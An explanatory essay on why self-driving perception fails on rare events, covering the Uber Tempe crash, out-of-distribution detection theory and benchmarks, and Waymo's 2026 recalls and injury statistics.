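Every time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without that history, it could only assume she was stationary or give her a goal typical of the class it had assigned her, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to follow its lane. Although she was crossing the road throughout, the software did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

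The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although it could still predict a crossing from someone's measured speed if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states more strongly that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" and that the software never classified her correctly because she was not at a crosswalk. The main report treats the wrong classes and the missing goal as separate weaknesses.

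By the time the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed the system to delay its response by one second in such cases, fearing that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system still did not brake hard, because Uber had ruled out emergency braking that could only soften a collision. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

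A correct prediction of her path would have helped much earlier, even with the wrong class. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, and braking within Uber's own limits would have stopped it in roughly 42 metres. The software needed to detect that something was moving into the car's lane, and her past positions contained that information whatever her class.

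It is unclear how much of the blame belongs to the training data. The classifications may have been unstable because the data had too few examples of people pushing bicycles at night, but the NTSB's analysis attributes the instability only to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Uber already knew that people might cross mid-block and prepared its operators for jaywalkers. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered such crossings. More recordings of people crossing this way might have made the classifications more stable, but they would not have changed the rule that discarded an object's history.

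Discarding the history, leaving out jaywalkers and suppressing the brakes were design decisions. Uber also chose to switch off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to prevent possible interference between radars. When the British organisation Thatcham Research restaged the crash with a standard Volvo of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

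Supervision failed too. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. Uber had cut operators per car from two to one about five months earlier and rarely checked the camera recordings of them.

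In a later simulation, Uber replayed the sensor data through newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. The new version changed classification, tracking and braking together, so the test can't show which change would have been enough.

The crash is therefore weak evidence that missing training data kills people. It is better evidence of what happens after a network fails to identify an object. The class "other" indicated that the object was unknown, but the planner treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

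### A score and a threshold

Many researchers try to produce such a warning more reliably. Their methods, known as out-of-distribution detection, check whether an input is unlike the training data. A typical method gives each input $x$ a familiarity score $s(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$x\text{ is }\begin{cases}\text{familiar} & \text{if } s(x)\ge\lambda,\\ \text{unfamiliar} & \text{if } s(x)<\lambda.\end{cases}$$

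The score could be the highest softmax probability, which has the weaknesses described above. Alternatively, the system could store the network's internal description of every training image and score a new image by how close its description is to its nearest neighbours.

A higher threshold catches more unfamiliar objects but also flags more familiar ones. Researchers often report FPR95, the share of familiar inputs that a method flags when its threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

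Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar objects are so rare. *ReinSeg* (2026), a paper on a detector that combines lidar and cameras, uses a test with 1,960 laser scans. An average scan has about 99,000 points, of which only 45 belong to unfamiliar objects. With an FPR95 of 1%, a detector would correctly flag about 42 points per scan and wrongly flag about 990, too many for a car to brake for every flagged point.

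Developers can reduce false alarms by ignoring isolated points or by waiting to see whether an alarm persists. But ignoring isolated points can miss a small object, which produces only a few points, and waiting delays the vehicle's reaction. Uber introduced its one-second delay to deal with false alarms.

The measure also slightly overstates how well detectors will work on the road. Researchers need a labelled collection of unfamiliar objects to find the threshold that catches 95% of them. A carmaker has to set the threshold before its cars meet such objects on the road, using whatever strange objects its engineers have collected or imagined.

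### Why no detector works for everything

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm trained only on familiar examples can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. By "learn" they mean that the detector's error approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are.

Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. For example, a blurred shape at the roadside could be a pedestrian or a kind of animal missing from the training data. The best answer depends on how often such animals appear, and a dataset without them contains no information about that.

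Fang and colleagues also proved that learning can fail when there is no overlap. For example, a training set might happen to contain nobody in bright yellow clothing. Such people may belong to the familiar distribution and merely be rare, or they may lie outside it. Because the same training set is possible in both cases, an algorithm would produce the same detector for both, and that detector would be wrong in one of them. More data might resolve the case of yellow clothing, but other cases like it would remain unresolved with any finite dataset.

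Choosing a better threshold does not solve this. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) obtained similar impossibility results for AUC, which needs no threshold and measures only how often familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones.

The theorems are less discouraging if engineers can assume something about the inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied the case where every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance from every familiar one. In that case, a detector that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. But engineers can't know in advance how many examples they will need unless the spread of familiar inputs is also limited.

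For a car, it is hard to justify the assumption that unfamiliar objects are far from the training data. A cow on a city street may be far from everything in that data, but a person pushing a bicycle is close to both pedestrians and cyclists. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do well because real data and the usual benchmarks have helpful properties such as this separation. The proofs rule out a detector that works everywhere, but a detector can still be useful on particular roads if its developers have evidence that the unfamiliar objects there differ enough from the training data.

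### Recent results on road scenes

Detectors have improved quickly on public tests. One of the main benchmarks, SegmentMeIfYouCan, has one track for larger unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road (*SAFe*, 2026). Researchers often train networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes, and then test how well the networks pick out the pixels of objects outside those classes.

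*LARAD* (2026) reports these results for the track with larger objects. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unfamiliar, averaged over a range of thresholds.

| Method | Average precision (higher is better) | FPR95 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PEBAL, 2022 | 49.1% | 40.8% |
| RbA, 2023 | 90.9% | 11.6% |
| *LARAD*, 2026 | 96.6% | 2.5% |

In four years, the share of familiar pixels that the better methods wrongly flag has fallen by a factor of about 16. Networks can therefore notice unfamiliar objects. Part of the improvement may come from broader training data, since LARAD starts from DINOv2, a network already trained on a large general collection of images. If that collection included cows and crates, those objects were not new to the network, even though they were missing from the driving data.

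Other tests give more mixed results. Schmidt and colleagues tried to detect whole images that differed from Cityscapes by comparing the network's internal description of each image with those of the training images.

| Unfamiliar images | False alarms when catching 95% |
|---|---|
| Real fog, rain, snow and night | 0.3% |
| Roads in India | 0.8% |
| Cityscapes with artificial rain | 4.5% |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 64.1% |

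The detector did almost perfectly on real bad weather but poorly on artificial fog. One possible reason is that the real images came from a different dataset with different cameras, while the artificial fog changed only the visibility. The detector may therefore have responded partly to the change of camera.

The fog that the detector missed was often too thin to matter much. Its false alarm rate fell from 84% in the lightest fog to 7% in the densest, while one network's pixel-labelling score fell from 75.8 to 68.5. The detector was therefore most reliable where fog lowered the score most, although an average over all pixels could still hide the network's failure to label a pedestrian in thin fog.

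Schmidt and colleagues also tested whether a network's own uncertainty, averaged over the image, could serve as the warning. For one network, this gave an AUC of 29.5% on the real bad-weather images, where guessing would give 50%. The network was usually less uncertain about snow, fog and darkness than about the ordinary scenes it had trained on. A car that relied on this signal would have been more likely to raise a warning in ordinary scenes than in the conditions its training data lacked.

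Small objects also remain difficult. On Lost & Found, a dataset of objects lying on the road, the better of the two networks tested had an FPR95 of 16.8%. Neither was trained on examples of unfamiliar objects, as many competing methods are. The figure is therefore worse than the best benchmark results, but perhaps closer to how a network would perform on an object no engineer has thought of.

### Models without a fixed list of classes

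The third premise of the "garbage in, garbage out" argument is about conventional perception systems, and newer models work differently. An open-vocabulary detector compares parts of an image with words that a user supplies, such as "mattress" or "cow". A vision-language model takes images and text as input and can answer questions in sentences. Both kinds learn from large collections of pictures with text, so they may recognise a cow on a road even if no driving dataset contains one.

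Open-vocabulary detectors fill many coverage gaps, but they can still choose only from the words engineers give them. If those words are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car", the detector will either label a mattress as one of these or leave it out. Using "any obstacle" helps only if the model has learned to connect that phrase with things like mattresses.

Evidence from road scenes that vision-language models help with unfamiliar objects is encouraging but limited. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) added features from a vision-language model to an existing detector, Mask2Anomaly, which raised pixel-level precision on larger unfamiliar objects by 6.4 points. The modified detector's results across the benchmark were the best or close to the best. The open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO overtook a detector trained on KITTI once Penquitt and colleagues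 filled in the dataset's missing labels, but KITTI mostly shows ordinary traffic.

Both results concern finding objects in recorded images. They don't show that a car would identify the object quickly enough, predict its movement and brake. The Tempe software detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but still failed at these later steps.

A car also has to identify the same object many times a second, from a slightly different angle each time. A model that is usually right but sometimes changes its answer could cause the same problem as the classifier in Tempe, unless the tracker keeps the object's history.

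## Putting rare events into training, and the record on the road

A fleet that only records its drives collects rare dangerous events very slowly, so developers look for other ways to get them into training. They search old recordings, generate artificial scenes and cut the uneventful parts out of tests. They also try to build cars that stay safe in situations these methods missed. Some evidence of how a driverless fleet performs on real roads comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver.

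### Searching the recordings

A fleet may have recorded a rare event without anyone noticing. If the event appears in one scene out of a million, an archive of 100 million scenes should contain about 100 examples. Nobody can look through the whole archive, but if a search narrows it to 10,000 scenes that include 90 of the examples, a small team can check all 10,000.

One tool for this is Meteor, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), it works in four steps:

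1. It finds a failure in the recordings, such as an obstacle that the car's network did not detect.
2. It generates a hypothesis about the cause. In Mobileye's example, the network underrates small, low objects that blend into the road.
3. It turns the hypothesis into a search for similar scenes. The search uses a vision-language model to compare what the scenes contain.
4. It checks whether the network fails on those scenes too. If so, they become training examples.

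The last step separates a real weakness from a single unlucky frame. Mobileye gives no figures for how much Meteor reduces failures, but Waymo researchers measured a related method in 2022. They chose extra training examples that were unlike the existing data, and their lidar detector's performance on rare objects improved by about 31%. They found that choosing examples by rarity worked better than choosing them by difficulty, because some difficult examples are ambiguous and more data won't help with them.

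In 2025 Waymo released a public dataset of rare situations for end-to-end driving systems, which use one model to turn camera images into a planned path. Its 4,021 segments contain about 12 hours of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If that is a share of driving time, recording 12 hours of them would take at least 40,000 hours of ordinary driving.

Mining can only find what a car has already recorded. Mobileye sets aside "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they will probably never recur, and concentrates on failures that repeat. This is sensible, but in Koopman's example with 100,000 equally rare kinds of surprise, almost every recorded surprise would be the only one of its kind. A search for failures also finds label errors, as Guo found in ImageNet, so somebody has to check the labels before retraining.

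### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

Once Meteor has found a weakness, a second Mobileye program, Genario, produces more examples of it. Genario creates a photorealistic synthetic version of the scene, then varies the obstacle's shape, size and position, the road layout, the light and the weather. Ten shapes, ten positions and ten kinds of weather would turn one recorded scene into 1,000.

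An ordinary simulator can label its pictures automatically, because the program placed every object in them. The labels are less certain to be correct when a neural network generates the pictures, because each label records what the developer asked for and the picture may show something else. Peng and Jin's image generator often produced such mismatches after training on noisy labels.

Some developers now use world models, which are networks trained on video to generate what happens next in a scene. In February 2026 Waymo described one based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo's model generates camera and lidar data together, and can produce scenes that the fleet has never recorded, such as an elephant in the road. The model learned about elephants from other video, which may contain very little about how they behave in front of a car.

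Simulated scenes can also differ from real ones in ways that people overlook but a network learns, like the single roadside texture in the game-engine images that misled the roadside detector. A team can check for this by training on synthetic scenes and testing on real ones, but the rarer the event, the fewer real scenes there are. Suppose the team has 10,000 synthetic images of mattresses on the road and only ten real ones. If the network detects seven of the ten, its true detection rate on real mattresses could plausibly be from 35% to 93%.

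Mobileye presents Genario as an extension of real data, not a replacement, and again publishes no before-and-after result.

### Tests without the uneventful miles

Shuo Feng and Henry Liu, who described the curse of rarity, took a different approach with colleagues in *Nature* in 2023. University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* describes their test, in which a real car drives on a test track while a computer adds virtual traffic around it. The researchers trained the virtual drivers on real traffic data, but first removed the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected. They kept the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light.

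The university says this cut the required test miles by 99.99%, but its headline gives a factor of 1,000, which would be 99.9%. The paper reports factors from 1,000 to 100,000.

A car will crash far more often in such a test than in normal traffic, so the raw crash rate is meaningless. Importance weighting corrects for this. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $c_i$ is 1 when encounter $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, then over $n$ encounters

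$$\text{estimated crash rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car crashes in 1% of these cut-ins and never otherwise. The testers raise the share of cut-ins to half of all encounters.

| | Ordinary traffic | Concentrated test |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins in 10,000 encounters | 1 | 5,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0.01 | 50 |
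| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Expected estimate of the crash rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Both methods give the right answer on average, but the testers would need 50 million ordinary encounters to observe 50 crashes.

The weights are only as accurate as the estimate of $p(x)$. If real drivers cut in once per 1,000 encounters, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. And if the virtual drivers never do something that real ones do, $q(x)$ is zero for that situation, and weighting can't correct for the omission. A real camera also can't record a virtual car, so the method mostly tests how well the vehicle responds to traffic, not whether its network can recognise an unfamiliar object.

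Concentrating rare events in a training set also has a side effect. Suppose half the training examples show a cut-in, and the network gives a new scene a 90% probability of being one. In traffic where one encounter in 10,000 is a cut-in, the same evidence supports a probability of only about 0.09%. Without a correction, the network will predict danger too often, and the car may brake unnecessarily. Developers can apply similar weights during training, or accept some needless braking because a missed hazard is worse.

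### Learning from near misses

A near miss is useful in training because, unlike a crash, it includes an action that prevented a collision. University of Michigan's *Self-driving cars* describes later research by Liu's group, published in *Nature Communications*, that trained driving software on both crashes and near misses. Liu says near misses occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing. Including them should therefore give training a much steadier signal.

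The work responds to what Liu calls the seesaw problem. Engineers find a weakness and train the software on variations of it. Later, another side of the same problem or a completely new problem appears. This can happen with any method that adds data, because retraining changes parameters that the network also uses in situations it already handled well.

The university reports that tests at its Mcity track showed a 90% improvement in the vehicle's "safety performance", but doesn't define that term. If it means crashes per test scenario, a car that used to crash in 10 scenarios out of 1,000 would now crash in one. It could also be a score that combines crashes with near misses. The university also doesn't make clear whether it compared the new software with software trained only on crashes, which would isolate the benefit of near misses, or with software trained on neither. A picture caption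 gives the improvement as "up to 90%", so the typical gain may be smaller. A result from deliberately dangerous scenarios on a test track doesn't mean that the car would have 90% fewer crashes in a city.

The software in this study controls the car's movements, so the result concerns decisions more than perception. Near misses are also hard to find when perception fails. If a car passes half a metre from a pedestrian its network never detected, its log may show nothing unusual. Someone would have to find the near miss through another sensor, a complaint or a second look at the video.

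### Coping with an event that nobody prepared for

A car may not need to have seen an object before to avoid it. If lidar detects a solid object 40 centimetres high in the car's lane, the car can stop without identifying it as a mattress. Engineers therefore combine sensors that work in different ways and program the car to slow down, pull over or respond safely in some other way when their readings conflict or the planner finds no acceptable path.

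Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if heavy rain or another shared cause blinds both to one obstacle in 10,000, they both miss at least one in 10,000, which is about a hundred times worse. Two networks trained on the same faulty labels can share a weakness in the same way, even if one uses a camera and the other uses lidar.

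A separate system can still help, as the Volvo's factory-fitted braking did when Thatcham Research restaged the Tempe crash. But to stop, a car must make the right decision as well as detect the hazard, as Waymo's May 2026 recall of 3,791 vehicles illustrates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded section of a 40-mph road on 20 April. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (2026) describes the defect as software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate and updated their maps.

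Limits of this kind can work even if the network never learns to handle floods, but someone has to know that floods are a problem and forecast where they will occur. The other remedies have similar requirements. A search needs a recording of the event and a reason to look for it, a simulator needs someone to think of the scene or a model that happens to generate it, and a concentrated test needs virtual drivers capable of the dangerous move. A safe stop requires the least advance knowledge, but something must still trigger it, and it can create a new hazard in some places, such as when a car stops in a fast freeway lane because of a plastic bag.

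### Injuries over 270 million miles

Waymo's latest safety analysis runs through June 2026 and covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. The analysis counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

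Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a 95% reduction. This implies about three crashes against an expected 58. A count that small could be partly luck, but even if the long-run figure for that distance were nine, the reduction would still be about 84%.

Waymo says an earlier edition of the analysis, with data through December 2025, used human crash rates on surface streets as its benchmark. If the newer edition does the same, the 82% is evidence about city driving, and we can infer little from it about freeways.

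Waymo has an interest in a good result, but an independent study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. This study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, so its 68% isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 82%. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo's rate was higher than the human one.

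### The closed freeway lanes

While the injury figures were improving on the human average, Waymo's cars kept driving into freeway lanes that road crews had closed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
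| 12 June | Waymo reports a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving with updated software |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Waymo detailed the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted in July to update its June report (NHTSA, 2026, letter to Waymo). The recall covered every fifth-generation car capable of driverless freeway travel, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, since they ran the same software.

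Waymo told NHTSA that its cars might enter construction zones at speed because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception error, while wrong priorities would be a planning error, perhaps by a car that detected the cones but moved between them to avoid something else. Waymo didn't say which of these happened in any particular case. The form's field for the cause is blank, and Waymo doesn't mention training data in the filing.

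The remedy addressed both possibilities. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other hazards more appropriately, and slow down when the car might be in one. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a closure, and improved its advance information about planned closures. Better advance information could keep a car away even if its network would have misread the cones.

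The incidents continued after the update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) pointed to an incident on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

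Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each of the November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of the month, Waymo had no final fix for the freeway recall and was keeping its cars off freeways in the interim. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

The other recall followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the software update for this problem on 6 November, before filing the recall. The case resembles the corner cases that unfold over time, in which a person disappears behind another object, but the report doesn't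 explain whether the software lost track of the officer or chose the wrong action.

### Were these unseen events?

Construction zones are common, and Waymo knew by April that its cars could enter closed ones. The autumn incidents therefore don't fit the simplest version of the claim that networks fail on events nobody has recorded. The training data may still have lacked a particular arrangement of cones, signs and traffic, but Waymo's explanation in June would also fit a system with plenty of examples and badly chosen priorities.

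The incidents are better evidence that a rare failure can persist after a repair. The June filing describes 13 entries into construction zones over about 38 days in the spring, and Waymo reported 11 closed-lane incidents over 40 days in the autumn. These counts don't show how much the update helped, because freeway mileage may have changed a great deal and the filing mentions other events without giving their number. Nobody outside the company can calculate whether the failure rate fell without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

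School buses provide a similar case. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights could drive on before the lights went off (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had evidently responded to the bus, so the problem was probably not a failure to detect it. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's update had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after the update was deployed.

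Shared software also makes rare failures come in groups, like the errors caused by the payroll programmer's wrong overtime rule. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the mistake affects one car, but seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on 18 May. With shared software, one good fix can also protect every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers.

The injury record is evidence against a stronger claim, that driverless cars usually fail when they meet unfamiliar events. Over 271 million miles, the cars must have met many situations with no close match in their training data, and only about 185 crashes caused an injury. But we can't tell from these totals why injuries were so rare. The cars' networks may have handled the unfamiliar situations correctly, a second sensor may have compensated for an error, or other drivers may have got out of the way.

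A good average can also coexist with a serious gap. The closed-lane incidents injured nobody, so they add nothing to the injury rate. If a single uncorrected weakness caused one injury crash per 10 million miles, it would add only about 27 crashes over the distance in Waymo's analysis, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 79%. The average also doesn't measure how often cars enter closed lanes, which is the figure that matters to a road crew working behind the cones.

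Before it reopens the freeways, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter. Total miles would be a poor measure, since most freeway miles contain no closure. If cars passed 300 closures without entering one, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% per closure. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take 3,000. The closures would also have to vary in layout, lighting and traffic, because repeated trips past the same closure would test only one layout.
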